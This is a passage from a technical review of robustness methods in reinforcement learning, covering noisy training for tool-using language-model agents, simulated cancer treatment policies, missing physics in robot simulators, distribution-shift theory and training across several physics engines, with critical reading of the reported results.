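In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) perturb multi-step tasks. A language model plays the user, who may be vague, change their mind or add irrelevant details. Another alters some tool results, producing errors, truncated answers or false information. The agent attempts each task 64 times, with noise in at most half the attempts. Training starts without noise and adds more whenever the success rate with noise comes within five percentage points of the rate without it, a schedule that resembles automatic domain randomization.

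The training algorithm scores each attempt relative to others at the same task:

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Noisy attempts form a separate group. Suppose the agent succeeds in three of four clean attempts and one of four noisy ones. If all eight attempts formed one group, every success would score +1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, each clean success scores +0.58 and the noisy success scores +1.73. The clean failure scores −1.73, while each noisy failure, which the tool may have caused, scores −0.58.

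These are average success rates on simulated food-delivery tasks for a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

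Adding noise to every training attempt removed most of the benefit of training, even in the noisy test. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a similar limit. Agents tolerated occasional random tool failures during training, but a failure rate of 10% clearly lowered their performance in a test without failures. Zhou and colleagues perturbed every sample without this loss in performance, probably because their altered texts still contained enough information to answer correctly. A truncated or false tool result can hide information that the agent needs.

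Several of the researchers behind *Learning to Act under Noise* also built the noisy test, which uses the same two categories of noise as the training, user noise and tool noise. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar failures.

### Trained on copies, tested on live apps

The tests so far ran in artificial environments. In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on copies of small apps inside WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, and tested it on the live apps. For each training task, a code-writing model built a working copy of the relevant part of the app from a recorded attempt at the task. The model's instructions required it to include decoy items beside the correct one, so that the agent could not succeed by choosing the only option.

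The agent trained on copies completed 63 of 149 new tasks in the live apps, according to human annotators. An agent trained in the live apps completed 61, and the starting model completed 55. Training on copies seems to have worked about as well as training on the real apps, at much lower cost. The two-task difference doesn't show that copies are better, and even the eight-task lead over the starting model could partly be chance. A copy can also use its own database to check whether an order is correct, whereas training in the live apps relied on another model's judgement of what appeared on the screen.

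*WebHarbor* (2026) reports larger gains on live websites. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained on copies of 123 websites completed 81.2% of the valid trials in one live benchmark and 70.4% in another. An agent built from the same model but trained on live sites scored 74.1% and 67.0%, and the starting model scored 60.2% and 47.0%. However, both sets of comparison figures come from an earlier paper, so the live sites may have changed between the tests, and the two agents trained on different tasks.

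Neither experiment measures what perturbation adds, because neither has a version with exact copies and no decoys. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It uses a language model to simulate the tools and create situations the agent handles badly. Agents trained this way outperformed agents trained only on unperturbed real interactions. In a separate experiment, agents that practised searching in entirely fictional worlds also improved on real search tasks.

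### A simulated cancer patient

A patient model has physical parameters, but nobody can measure them as directly as a robot's weight. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies that decide each month whether a patient with advanced prostate cancer should take the drug abiraterone. Continuous treatment depletes the drug-sensitive cancer cells, leaving the resistant ones to grow without competition. Pausing the drug lets the sensitive cells recover and hold the resistant ones back.

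The simulator consists of two equations, for the number of sensitive cells S and resistant cells R:

dS/dt = r_S S [1 − (S + R) / (κ(1 − 0.95u))]

dR/dt = r_R R [1 − (αS + R) / κ]

Here u is 1 during treatment and 0 otherwise, r_S and r_R are growth rates, and κ is the number of cells that the available nutrients and space can support. Treatment reduces this capacity by 95% for sensitive cells only. The competition parameter α is estimated at 6, which means that one sensitive cell holds back the resistant cells as much as six resistant cells would. The estimates come from the blood tests of 32 real patients.

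The policy cannot observe S or R. Each month it receives the level of PSA, a blood marker that tracks the total number of cancer cells, relative to the level before treatment. A recurrent network lets it use earlier measurements. The policy earns a reward of 1 for every 28-day month completed before the tumour grows to 1.2 times its original size. An episode lasts at most 65 months, so the return is the patient's progression-free time in months, up to that limit.

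To perturb the model, the researchers drew 32 pairs of multipliers, one for α and one for the growth rates, and kept them fixed. Every month, the simulator uses one of these pairs. It picks the pair at random with probability 1 − ρ, and an adversary picks it with probability ρ. Training looks for

max over π of min over σ of J(π, σ)

where σ is the adversary's strategy, so this is a worst-case objective in which ρ limits the adversary's influence. The adversary is a neural network and gets four updates for each update of the policy. For the test, the researchers trained a new adversary against each finished policy.

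The table gives mean progression-free months for 1,000 simulated patients. The robust policy was trained with ρ = 0.25. Brackets show the share of patients whose cancer progressed more than three months earlier than it would have under continuous treatment.

| Test | Ordinary policy | Robust policy | Clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed model | 50.35 (0.2%) | 48.77 (0.0%) | 29.58 (28.4%) |
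| Random pair each month (ρ = 0) | 45.74 (8.9%) | 53.31 (1.0%) | 19.04 (44.4%) |
| Adversary in a quarter of months (ρ = 0.25) | 39.12 (12.2%) | 46.57 (1.3%) | 17.92 (45.9%) |
| Adversary in every month (ρ = 1) | 17.46 (29.1%) | 23.26 (0.6%) | 11.65 (65.1%) |

The clinical rule pauses the drug when PSA falls below half its original level and resumes it when PSA returns to the original level. Doctors have tried this rule on 17 real patients, with encouraging results. In this study, the learned policies treated only simulated patients.

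The robust policy did 1.58 months worse than the ordinary policy in the unperturbed model and 5.8 to 7.6 months better in the perturbed ones. It did better with random pairs than without perturbation because the multipliers for α average more than 1, which makes the resistant cells easier to suppress. The ordinary policy did 4.6 months worse with random pairs than without perturbation, so it was evidently tuned to one set of parameters.

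Xie and colleagues repeated the tests with 32 new pairs from the same distribution. With ρ = 0.25 the robust policy's lead was about the same, but with ρ = 1 it fell from 5.8 months to 1.9. Some of the protection against a constant adversary may therefore be specific to the pairs used in training.

The robust policy also coped better with measurement errors, which were absent from its training. With random errors of up to about 20% in the PSA measurements, it achieved 38.65 months, compared with 32.96 for the ordinary policy and 44.49 for a policy trained on such errors. Training on altered dynamics thus provided about half the benefit of training on measurement errors.

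The monthly changes are harder to justify medically, because a wrong estimate of α would normally stay wrong, whereas the simulator can move α from one extreme to the other in a month. The researchers also tested standard dynamics randomization by training an ordinary policy on a broad population in which each simulated patient had fixed values of α and growth. On simulated versions of the 32 real patients, that policy achieved 33.99 months with ρ = 0.25, compared with 43.31 for worst-case training on the same population. Variation between patients therefore did not fully prepare the policy for changes within a patient. The broad population's values of α also stopped at 8, well below the highest in the test.

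The perturbed values of α run from about 2 to 18, a ninefold range. The robot experiments described earlier typically varied mass by only 10% to 40% up or down. The lower end of the α range comes from an earlier model of the same treatment, and the researchers checked that the upper end lay within the range of competition strengths reported between species in nature. For a language-model agent, the closest equivalent to α is the rate at which each failure occurs. An operator could estimate that rate from records of real use, but only for failures already on the list.

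## Physical effects and states missing from the training simulator

Randomizing a simulator changes the parameters in its equations but not the equations themselves. If the equations omit a physical effect that the real machine has, no sampled parameter values will add it. The training data can also lack states that the real machine may often reach, because the data comes from the states the policy reaches in training.

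### A friction law with the wrong shape

Suppose a simulator computes the friction on a cart as bv, where v is the speed and b is a coefficient that the engineer can set. Friction on the real cart is 1 + v newtons, so part of it is constant. The engineer measures 2 newtons at 1 metre per second and 3 newtons at 2 metres per second, then picks the b with the smallest total squared error:

b = (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) / (1² + 2²) = 1.6

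| Speed (m/s) | Real friction (N) | Simulated friction (N) | Error (N) | b that would be exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.16 | −0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | +1.4 | 1.25 |

The simulated cart has too little friction at low speeds and too much at high ones. Randomizing the friction coefficient b between 1.25 and 11 would cover the correct value for every speed in the table, but b stays fixed during an episode, so each simulated cart would have the correct friction at only one speed. At rest, the simulated friction is zero for any b, so a push of 0.5 newtons moves every simulated cart but not the real one.

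If the engineer had measured friction only at 1 metre per second, b = 2 would have fitted perfectly and the engineer would have missed the problem. *TAM* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, similarly notes that a recorded motion may involve only part of the dynamics, so several parameter settings can fit it equally well.

A delay missing from the simulator also causes an error that depends on speed. If the controller receives a pole's angle 20 milliseconds late, the angle is wrong by 0.02 radians when the pole turns at 1 radian per second, and by 0.1 radians at 5 radians per second. A constant correction to the sensor reading would work for only one speed and direction.

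Adding a constant friction term or a delay to the code would fix both simulators, and the missing effect would become one more parameter to fit or randomize. Other effects are harder to add, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many of them. Real robot limbs bend and vibrate, while most simulators treat them as rigid. A battery's voltage drops under load, which lowers the torque the motors can produce, and the size of the drop depends on the battery's temperature and age. Manufacturers build filters and current limits into motor electronics that customers usually cannot inspect. Surfaces in contact deform and switch between sticking and slipping, and air turbulence is chaotic. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on robot hands, adds rolling resistance and soft materials to the list, both of which simulators simplify to save computing time.

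### A quadruped that needed a better motor model

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained controllers for the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. When the controller was free to find its own gait in the baseline simulator, it learned only a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. They traced the failure to two omissions from the simulator.

The simulator's standard motors always met their targets by the end of a time step, so they stayed stable at settings that would make a real motor oscillate. The researchers replaced them with a model based on the supplied voltage V:

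current = (V − K × motor speed) / R

torque = K × current

where K is the motor constant and R the electrical resistance. With this model, the real robot still often sank to the ground, because a real motor's torque levels off at high currents. The researchers therefore replaced the second equation with a curve that flattens. The baseline simulator also had no delay, whereas they measured 3 milliseconds in the motors' own control loop and typically 15 to 19 in the loop that runs the neural network.

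They then compared three ways of training the robot to trot: in the baseline simulator, in the baseline simulator with random pushes, and in the improved simulator with random pushes. The pushes were strong, 130 to 220 newtons for 0.06 seconds. For each method, they trained 100 controllers, selected the three with the highest simulated returns and ran each three times on the robot. All the selected controllers did well in simulation, but on the robot both groups from the baseline simulator performed poorly, while the group from the improved simulator did about as well as in simulation. Controllers trained without either the motor model or the delay also failed on the robot.

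He and Xu cite this work as showing that dynamics randomization alone was insufficient. However, the comparison tested random pushes and included no group trained with randomized parameters in the baseline simulator. The conclusion is still plausible, because Tan and colleagues found in other experiments that random pushes and randomized parameters had similar effects.

Randomization did help once the simulator was better. With randomization and only four sensor inputs, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs. The simulator still had errors. The real robot trotted at 0.60 metres per second, compared with 0.50 in simulation, and galloped at 1.18, compared with 1.34.

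### How much error remains after fitting

Fitting a simulator's parameters to a real robot can leave much of the prediction error uncorrected. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) fitted the lag and strength of the motors in eight groups of joints on a real humanoid, the Booster K1, then simulated the robot's response to commands from recordings not used for fitting. Compared with the default parameters, the three methods tested reduced the prediction cost by 14.4%, 11.9% and 10.0%.

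More than 85% of the cost therefore remained, but not all of that is structural error, because the researchers did not fit the body's inertia or centre of mass, and sensor noise also adds to the cost. Fitting can help much more when the default values are poor. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that fitting friction, motor inertia and delay, which had all started at zero, reduced a robot's joint-angle error from about 7 degrees to under 2.

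Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, compared fitted parameters with a learned correction on the Unitree G1, a humanoid that had to perform jumps and kicks. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a policy in simulation, run it on the target system and record the states and actions.
2. Start the simulator in a recorded state and apply the recorded action plus a correction, Δa(s, a), computed by a second network. Train this network to make the simulated motion match the recording.
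3. Freeze the correction, build it into the simulator and train the policy further there.
4. Deploy the policy without the correction.

For example, if the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the correction learns to weaken the leg commands, and the policy then has to learn to jump with weaker legs.

In the first test, a second simulator, IsaacSim, took the place of the real robot. The researchers replayed its recorded actions in the training simulator, IsaacGym, and measured how far the body parts ended up from their recorded positions, in millimetres:

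| Correction | After 0.25 s | After 0.5 s | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 33.3 | 80.8 |
| Best-fitting parameters | 19.4 | 32.1 | 77.6 |
| Learned correction to the next state | 24.4 | 36.5 | 68.1 |
| Learned correction to the action | 19.9 | 26.8 | 37.9 |

After one second of replay, the best-fitting mass, centre of mass and motor settings had removed 4% of the error, while the action correction had removed 53%. The parameter search covered a limited set of values, so a finer search might have removed somewhat more. The methods differed little after a quarter of a second, so an error that matters over a whole jump can be hard to see in a short replay.

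On the real robot, training with the correction reduced the tracking error from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a motion absent from the correction's training data. The original policy had already trained with basic dynamics randomization, so the correction improved on what that randomization achieved. The hardware test did not include a policy trained with fitted parameters, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement simple fitting could have achieved.

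Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 motions recorded on real robots, and two robots broke during data collection. Gao and colleagues therefore used 100 recordings to correct only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage is hard to model.

A learned correction can include effects that nobody has written an equation for. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) instead fits a few physical motor parameters. An engineer can check these directly, but they cannot represent every effect that depends on the motor's recent history. Both approaches need recordings from the real system.

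### Random forces in place of missing physics

Without such recordings, the engineer can try to make the policy robust enough that the missing physics doesn't matter. Nick Jakobi proposed an extreme version of this in the 1990s. Muratore and colleagues quote him as saying that "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" the simulations are, provided that the controllers work reliably in them. The Minitaur controllers that withstood strong pushes in the baseline simulator but failed on the robot are evidence against taking this literally.

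Random forces can still replace some missing effects, because an omitted effect acts on the machine like an extra force. If b is 1 in the friction example, only the constant 1 newton of friction is missing. A constant force of −1 newton reproduces it while the cart moves right. When the cart moves left, real friction points right but the constant force still points left, so the simulated force is wrong by 2 newtons. The random networks that Cha and colleagues used on their humanoid can reverse a force when the motion reverses, but a random draw will rarely have exactly the right pattern.

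A delay is harder to imitate. If the motor carries out an old command instead of the current one, the missing force is

force from the old command − force from the current command

This is zero while the command stays constant and largest when the command suddenly reverses. A random force that depends only on the current motion cannot reproduce this pattern.

Altering recorded transitions is more limited, because Queeney and Benosman's formula only scales the recorded motion up or down. If a push of 0.5 newtons moves the simulated cart but not the real one, the cart still moves in every altered version.

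Gao and colleagues compared their learned correction with random noise added to the actions. They trained policies further in IsaacGym and tested them in a third simulator, Genesis. Moderate noise improved tracking, but the learned correction improved it more, with an error of 126 millimetres. The paper gives the error at the best noise level as 150 millimetres in one passage and 173 in another. The learned correction was largest at the ankles and knees and differed between left and right, which uniform noise cannot reproduce. They also drew the noise between 0 and 1 and then scaled it, so it was never negative, and noise centred on zero might have done better.

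A simulator can produce a good policy without being accurate everywhere. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which choosing a simulator's parameters for good control worked better than using the most likely values. They also recommend slower, less aggressive motion during early deployment. In the friction example, the fitted simulator's error is at most 0.4 newtons between 1 and 2 metres per second, so a policy that stays in that range avoids the large errors.

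### States that the policy never visits in training

Even a simulator with the right equations may not produce the data a policy needs. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove this with an example of two states and two actions. The example can be pictured as a robot that earns a reward of 1 per step while upright and 0 while on the floor. The robot always starts upright and never falls in training, but at deployment it may fall with probability ρ at each step. It has two ways to get up, one that usually works and one that usually fails, and the training data cannot show which is which.

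Suppose ρ is 0.1, the recovery probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and an episode has three steps. Only a fall after the first step leaves time to get up and earn another reward, so choosing the wrong recovery lowers the expected reward by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08 points per episode in the worst case. The agent can only guess, so it loses 0.04 points on average, and more training episodes would not reduce this loss. Lu and colleagues prove that for some environments the total loss of any algorithm grows at least in proportion to ρHK, where H is the number of steps in an episode and K is the number of episodes. They call this support shift, because some states that have zero probability in training have positive probability in deployment.

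A tiny probability of falling in training barely helps. If the probability is 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the number of steps in an episode, a robot with 30-step episodes falls about once in a billion opportunities.

The difficulty disappears if the worst state is worth nothing whatever the agent does. Lu and colleagues assume that in some state even the best policy has a worst-case return of zero. A robot that can never get up after a fall satisfies this, since it no longer matters which recovery it tries. Under this assumption, the worst-case value of the next state is

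(1 − ρ) × min E_p[ V(s′) ]

where the minimum covers only distributions p that make no next state more than 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as in training. States with zero probability in training drop out of the calculation. The researchers' algorithm then needs a number of episodes of order

min(H, 1/ρ) × H² S A / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the permitted loss.

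This result is less useful for a deterministic simulator, where only the factor 1 − ρ remains. That factor makes the policy give less weight to future rewards but doesn't make it guard any better against small errors.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, replace the zero-value assumption with a measure of how badly the training data cover deployment:

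C = max over policies, steps and states of (probability of the state in the worst case / probability of the state in training)

If a policy reaches a state in 1 of every 1,000 training episodes but 1 of every 10 worst-case episodes, C is at least 100. In the robot example, C is infinite. The number of episodes their algorithm needs is proportional to C, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this dependence in general. Their analysis covers sets defined by total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence, among others, but for Kullback-Leibler sets with a fixed radius it also assumes that no possible transition is extremely rare. C is a maximum over all policies, including very poor ones, so it can be large even when a sensible policy would collect good data.

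### Reaching more states

Both hardness results assume that the agent has to reach a state by acting. Most simulators let the engineer start an episode in any state, so the agent doesn't have to get there on its own. A few episodes that begin with the agent on the floor would show which recovery works. The hardness results therefore matter most when the training environment is real equipment or software that the engineer cannot reset freely.

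Gao and colleagues needed varied starting states even without a dynamics shift. When every episode started at the beginning of a jump, their policies failed to learn it, because a robot that cannot yet land gets little useful practice at the rest of the motion. So they started episodes at random points in the motion, with matching positions and speeds. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such resets can also create situations that never occur on a real machine. The simulator's physics also have to be right from the new starting state, so starting a robot mid-slide doesn't help much if the friction law is wrong.

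Random pushes and adversaries expose the policy to more states by moving the robot during training. Tan and colleagues pushed the simulated Minitaur off balance, so it had to learn to recover. An adversary can find harmful states that random pushes rarely reach, but only within its force limit and the simulator's physics. Pushing the robot, whether randomly or adversarially, doesn't add effects missing from the simulator, such as battery drain.

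Altering recorded transitions doesn't widen coverage in this sense. The critic evaluates the altered next state, but the robot never goes there, so no recorded step starts from it. For example, if the robot is upright in every record, changing its motion by 20% will not produce data about getting up.

Giving the policy fewer inputs can make unfamiliar states less of a problem. Tan and colleagues compared controllers that used four measurements of the body's tilt and rotation with controllers that also used the eight motor angles. The 12-input controllers did better in simulation but worse on the robot. The researchers suspect that with more inputs, real observations are less likely to resemble any from training. A policy can also stop when it reaches unfamiliar states, as in Goel and colleagues' method. They point out that if training and test states don't overlap at all, even unlimited demonstrations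 from training cannot determine the right actions.

### What different robustness tests can detect

Most of the robustness tests described so far change the parameters of the simulator used for training, as Queeney and Benosman did with pole length and torso density. Such tests can detect a policy that depends on one parameter value, but they cannot detect structural error in the simulator. For example, a policy that moves the cart with pushes of 0.5 newtons could pass the test at every value of b and still fail to move the real cart.

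Testing a policy in another simulator can reveal that it depends on one program's contact model or numerical solver. Gao and colleagues trained policies in IsaacGym. On the hardest motions, the policies' tracking error was 116 millimetres in IsaacGym, 148 in IsaacSim and 175 in Genesis. Such tests are cheap and safe enough to cover many motions and random seeds. But two simulators may omit the same physical effect. If both treat the robot's limbs as rigid, similar results in both don't show how the policy would perform when the limbs bend.

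Hardware tests include every effect present during the test, whether or not anyone has thought of it. A failure does not reveal its own cause, though, so Tan and colleagues had to remove the motor model and the delay separately to show that both mattered. Replaying recorded real actions in the simulator helps with diagnosis. Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error as

(1/T) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

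where the sum runs over the T steps of the recording. An engineer can fit the parameters to slow motions and then replay fast ones. If the error grows steadily with speed, as in the friction example, the equations probably lack something.

Replay error measures the simulator's accuracy, which is only indirectly related to how well policies perform. Aljalbout and colleagues also recommend testing several policies in simulation and on the robot, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. If it is close to 1, simulation is a good guide to which policy will work better on the robot. If it is low, a policy that improves in simulation may not improve on the robot, even if the policies score well there on average.

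Hardware results usually come from few trials on one type of robot. Tan and colleagues' main comparison used nine runs per method, and Gao and colleagues measured the real-world improvement on two motions. He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning. In 145 papers, the experiment isolated the effect of what was transferred, but only 15 of these also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication of any of the claims.

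## Training across several separately built environments

An engineer can train a single policy in several environments that different teams built, such as three physics engines with different contact models. A policy that depends on the peculiarities of one environment loses reward in the others. With a single simulator, the engineer has to guess which properties might differ elsewhere and perturb those.

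### What a second environment can reveal

Suppose a cart-pole controller receives two readings of the pole's angle. One comes from a slightly noisy sensor, and the other is an exact copy of the true angle that exists only because of how someone wrote the simulator. The policy earns the most reward by using the copy and ignoring the sensor, and more data from the same simulator wouldn't change that. In a second simulator, the copy might equal twice the true angle, so the same policy would push much too hard. Data from both simulators show that only the sensor reading has the same relationship to the true angle in each.

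Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, tried this on the cart-pole swing-up task. They added copies of the state to the observations, multiplied by 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 3 in the test environment. They put noise on the original state only. Because the observations also included an environment label, an ordinary policy could learn to halve the copies in the second training environment, a rule that is useless when the factor is 3.

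The paper's method lost much less performance in the test than an ordinary algorithm trained on the same two environments. In this method, one network compresses the observations, and a second network predicts from the compressed version which environment the data came from. Training penalizes the first network whenever the second predicts correctly, which makes the first less likely to keep the copies.

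The general idea is to look for a part of the observation, φ(x), for which

P_e(y | φ(x), a) is the same in every training environment e

where y is something the policy needs to predict, such as the reward. With one environment there is nothing to compare, so every choice of φ passes the test. When the relationships are linear, Zhang and colleagues search for φ directly:

1. Collect transitions from all the environments and label each with its source.
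2. Find the variables that predict the reward by the same rule everywhere.
3. For each variable found, find the variables that predict its next value by the same rule everywhere.
4. Repeat until no new variables turn up.

On the cart-pole, the first pass finds the position and angle, and the next adds their velocities. The search provably finds the right variables with high probability, but only if the environments differ in suitable ways. If both environments had multiplied the copies by 1, the second environment would have added no information. The search time also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

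Two training environments can be enough if they differ in the right respect. *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) compares a policy that uses only an invariant variable with one that also uses a variable whose meaning changes between environments. With either two or six training environments, only the first policy's worst-case loss stayed bounded in unseen environments.

An engineer who already suspected that the copied reading was a problem could get the same benefit from one simulator by randomizing the copy's scale. Perturbation works when someone knows what to perturb, but a second environment can expose a false regularity that nobody thought of.

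These results don't carry over directly to physics engines. Zhang and colleagues assume that the environments share the same underlying dynamics and differ only in irrelevant parts of the observation, whereas two engines compute different motions. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, acknowledge that full invariance may be too strong a requirement. They prove that a weaker condition is enough for zero-shot transfer under suitable assumptions: the effect of an action must stay the same, but the general level of the outcome can change.

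### Uncertainty about an environment the policy has never met

A limited set of training environments leaves some uncertainty about the next one, which ordinary training does not account for. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading a hand-drawn map works every time in the training zoos, because the robot can learn those maps, but the robot may misread a new one. Training therefore selects the map, even if the robot would read fewer than 95% of new maps correctly and so do better by looking through the windows.

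Even if the robot's sensors show the complete state, it faces the same kind of problem as in a latent MDP, because many environments are consistent with its training data. A good policy therefore has to react to signs that it was wrong about the environment.

In one experiment, an agent had to guess the label of an image, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it was right. When the trained agent guessed wrong on a new image, it repeated that guess indefinitely. It had learned the labels of the training images, so it had not learned to try another label after a wrong guess. If one label has a probability of 80% and another 20%, trying them in that order loses 0.2 points on average, while repeating the first guess loses a point at every step in a fifth of the episodes.

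### A humanoid trained in three physics engines

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid in up to three engines at once: IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis. Each policy had to imitate one of 14 recorded motions. An attempt failed if the average position error of the body parts exceeded half a metre at any point. The researchers then tested the policies in a fourth engine, MuJoCo, without having randomized any physical parameters. These are the success rates:

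| Training engines | IsaacGym | IsaacSim | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 3.6% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| All three | 92.9% | 100% | 56.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 52.8 percentage points in MuJoCo is relative to IsaacSim, the worst single engine. The improvement over IsaacGym, the best one, is 6.4 points. The rates are consistent with ten attempts at each of the 14 motions, in which case the 6.4-point difference would be nine successes out of 140. The paper gives only averages, so this difference might change if the policies were retrained with another random seed.

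Training on IsaacSim and Genesis together did slightly worse in MuJoCo than training on Genesis alone. Adding IsaacGym brought the big improvement, but IsaacGym by itself reached a 50% success rate. These results suggest that including a suitable engine matters more than the number of engines. An engineer who doesn't know which engine is suitable still benefits from including all three, because picking one at random would give an average success rate of 22%.

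Other combinations give stronger support for mixing. Policies trained on both IsaacSim and Genesis succeeded in 40% of attempts in IsaacGym, far more than those trained on either engine alone. Policies trained on both IsaacGym and Genesis succeeded in 82.9% of attempts in IsaacSim, compared with 32.1% and 72.1% for policies trained on only one of the two.

Policies have to train in all the engines at the same time. In a comparison on five motions, Lei and colleagues also trained policies in one engine after another. Success in an engine left out of this training rose by only 3.5 points for IsaacSim and 4.9 for Genesis, and it fell for IsaacGym and MuJoCo. Adding a third stage sometimes made the policy worse in an engine it had already trained on, because later training overwrote what it had learned earlier.

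The comparison with parameter randomization covers one motion, "Kobe". Policies trained with randomized parameters in either IsaacGym or IsaacSim succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo. Training on both engines without randomization also gave 10%, but with a smaller tracking error. Adding Genesis raised the rate to 100%. The comparison has no policy trained with randomized parameters in Genesis alone, so the gain may have come from Genesis suiting this motion.

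Lei and colleagues also ran policies on a real G1, and all of them worked without further training. These policies had been trained in several engines with randomized parameters. The paper reports no hardware test of a policy trained in a single engine, so the trial shows that combining several engines with randomization can work, but not that the additional engines helped. Gao and colleagues' policies had also run on a real G1 after training in one engine with basic randomization.

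### The theorem behind PolySim

The paper also offers a proof that mixing engines reduces the sim-to-real gap, which it defines as the largest difference, over all policies, between the return in simulation and in reality. For engine i, the gap is at most

[γ / (1 − γ)] × L × Δᵢ

As in SPiDR's bound, L measures how quickly values change with the state. Δᵢ is the largest distance, over all states and actions, between the engine's next-state distribution and the real one. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, a form of optimal transport in which the penalty is how far the probability moves. The mixture has the transition model

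p_mix(s′ | s, a) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(s′ | s, a)

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than any single engine is, so its bound is lower. To conclude that the gap itself is lower, the proof also needs the best single engine's gap to be as large as its bound allows, which isn't true in general.

The main assumption is less natural than it looks. Suppose a real cart moves 1.00 centimetre after some action, while engine A computes 0.98 and engine B 1.02. An equal mixture of the engines gives 0.98 half of the time and 1.02 the other half, so its distance from reality is still 0.02, even though reality lies exactly halfway between the two engines' results. Whenever the real outcome is certain, the mixture's distance from reality at a given state and action is the weighted average of the engines' distances, so it can't be smaller than the closest engine's.

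Mixing can still lower the maximum error if the engines are wrong in different situations. If engine A is off by 0.04 only when a foot lands, and engine B is off by 0.04 only when a foot slides, an equal mixture is never off by more than 0.02. But if A is always off by 0.02 and B by 0.10, an equal mixture is off by 0.06, which is worse than using A alone. Choosing good weights requires measurements of the real system, which the engineer may not have.

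The theorem also assumes a mixture that picks a new engine at every step, whereas each PolySim episode in the experiments uses a single engine throughout. Redrawing a parameter at every step differs from drawing it once per episode in the same way. The latent MDP of Chen and colleagues correctly describes training with one engine per episode, but their bounds for a finite set of environments assume that the real system is one of them.

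### Blending engines instead of switching between them

A simulator has to interpolate between the engines to make the cart move 1.00 centimetre. In *PaletteSim*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to interpolate contact behaviour. Their simulator first calculates how a body would move if it touched nothing, and the network then corrects the result for contacts and joint limits. They trained the network on 251,000 simulated trajectories from four engines (MuJoCo, PhysX, PyBullet and RaiSim). The network also takes two numbers as input, which give a point on a plane where each engine has its own quadrant. Moving the point between quadrants produces contact behaviour between that of the engines.

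Son and colleagues fitted the two numbers, together with the usual physical parameters, to recordings of a walking G1 and of tossed boxes. On held-out recordings, prediction loss was 20.4% lower for walking and 8.1% lower for boxes than with the best fixed setting for a single engine. Some real contact behaviour therefore seems to fall between what the engines simulate, so a policy trained by switching between engines never encounters it in training.

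During policy training, the simulator draws the two numbers once per episode, along with randomized physical parameters. The researchers compared a walking policy trained this way with one trained in a fast version of MuJoCo, using the same network, reward and parameter randomization. On a real G1, the first policy's average position error over 16 settings was 25.9% lower. This hardware test is closer to a fair comparison than PolySim's, but the two simulators also differ in how they compute each step. A policy trained in a neural simulator of MuJoCo alone would have shown how much the other three engines contributed.

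### How many environments, and how different

Studies of how well policies handle new environments long relied on computer games. In Procgen, a benchmark of games with program-generated levels, an agent typically trains on 200 levels and is then tested on new ones. Ghosh and colleagues trained an ordinary agent on 50 levels of a maze game. By the end of training, it scored lower on new mazes than the random policy it had started from.

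They also proposed a remedy that needs no additional levels, which is to train four policies on different, overlapping selections of the training levels and penalize them for disagreeing. With 200 levels, this beat ordinary training on three of four games and matched it on the fourth. However, each game's levels all come from one program, so they are closer to perturbed copies of a simulator than to separately built environments.

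Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, provide a more direct test for language models. Each of their environments is a program that generates one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. They trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with otherwise identical settings, then tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. Accuracy rose with every increase for all four models. A lack of data can't explain the lower accuracy with fewer environments, since even one can generate an unlimited number of problems. However, there was only one collection of each size, so the results for the smallest collections may partly reflect which environments they contained.

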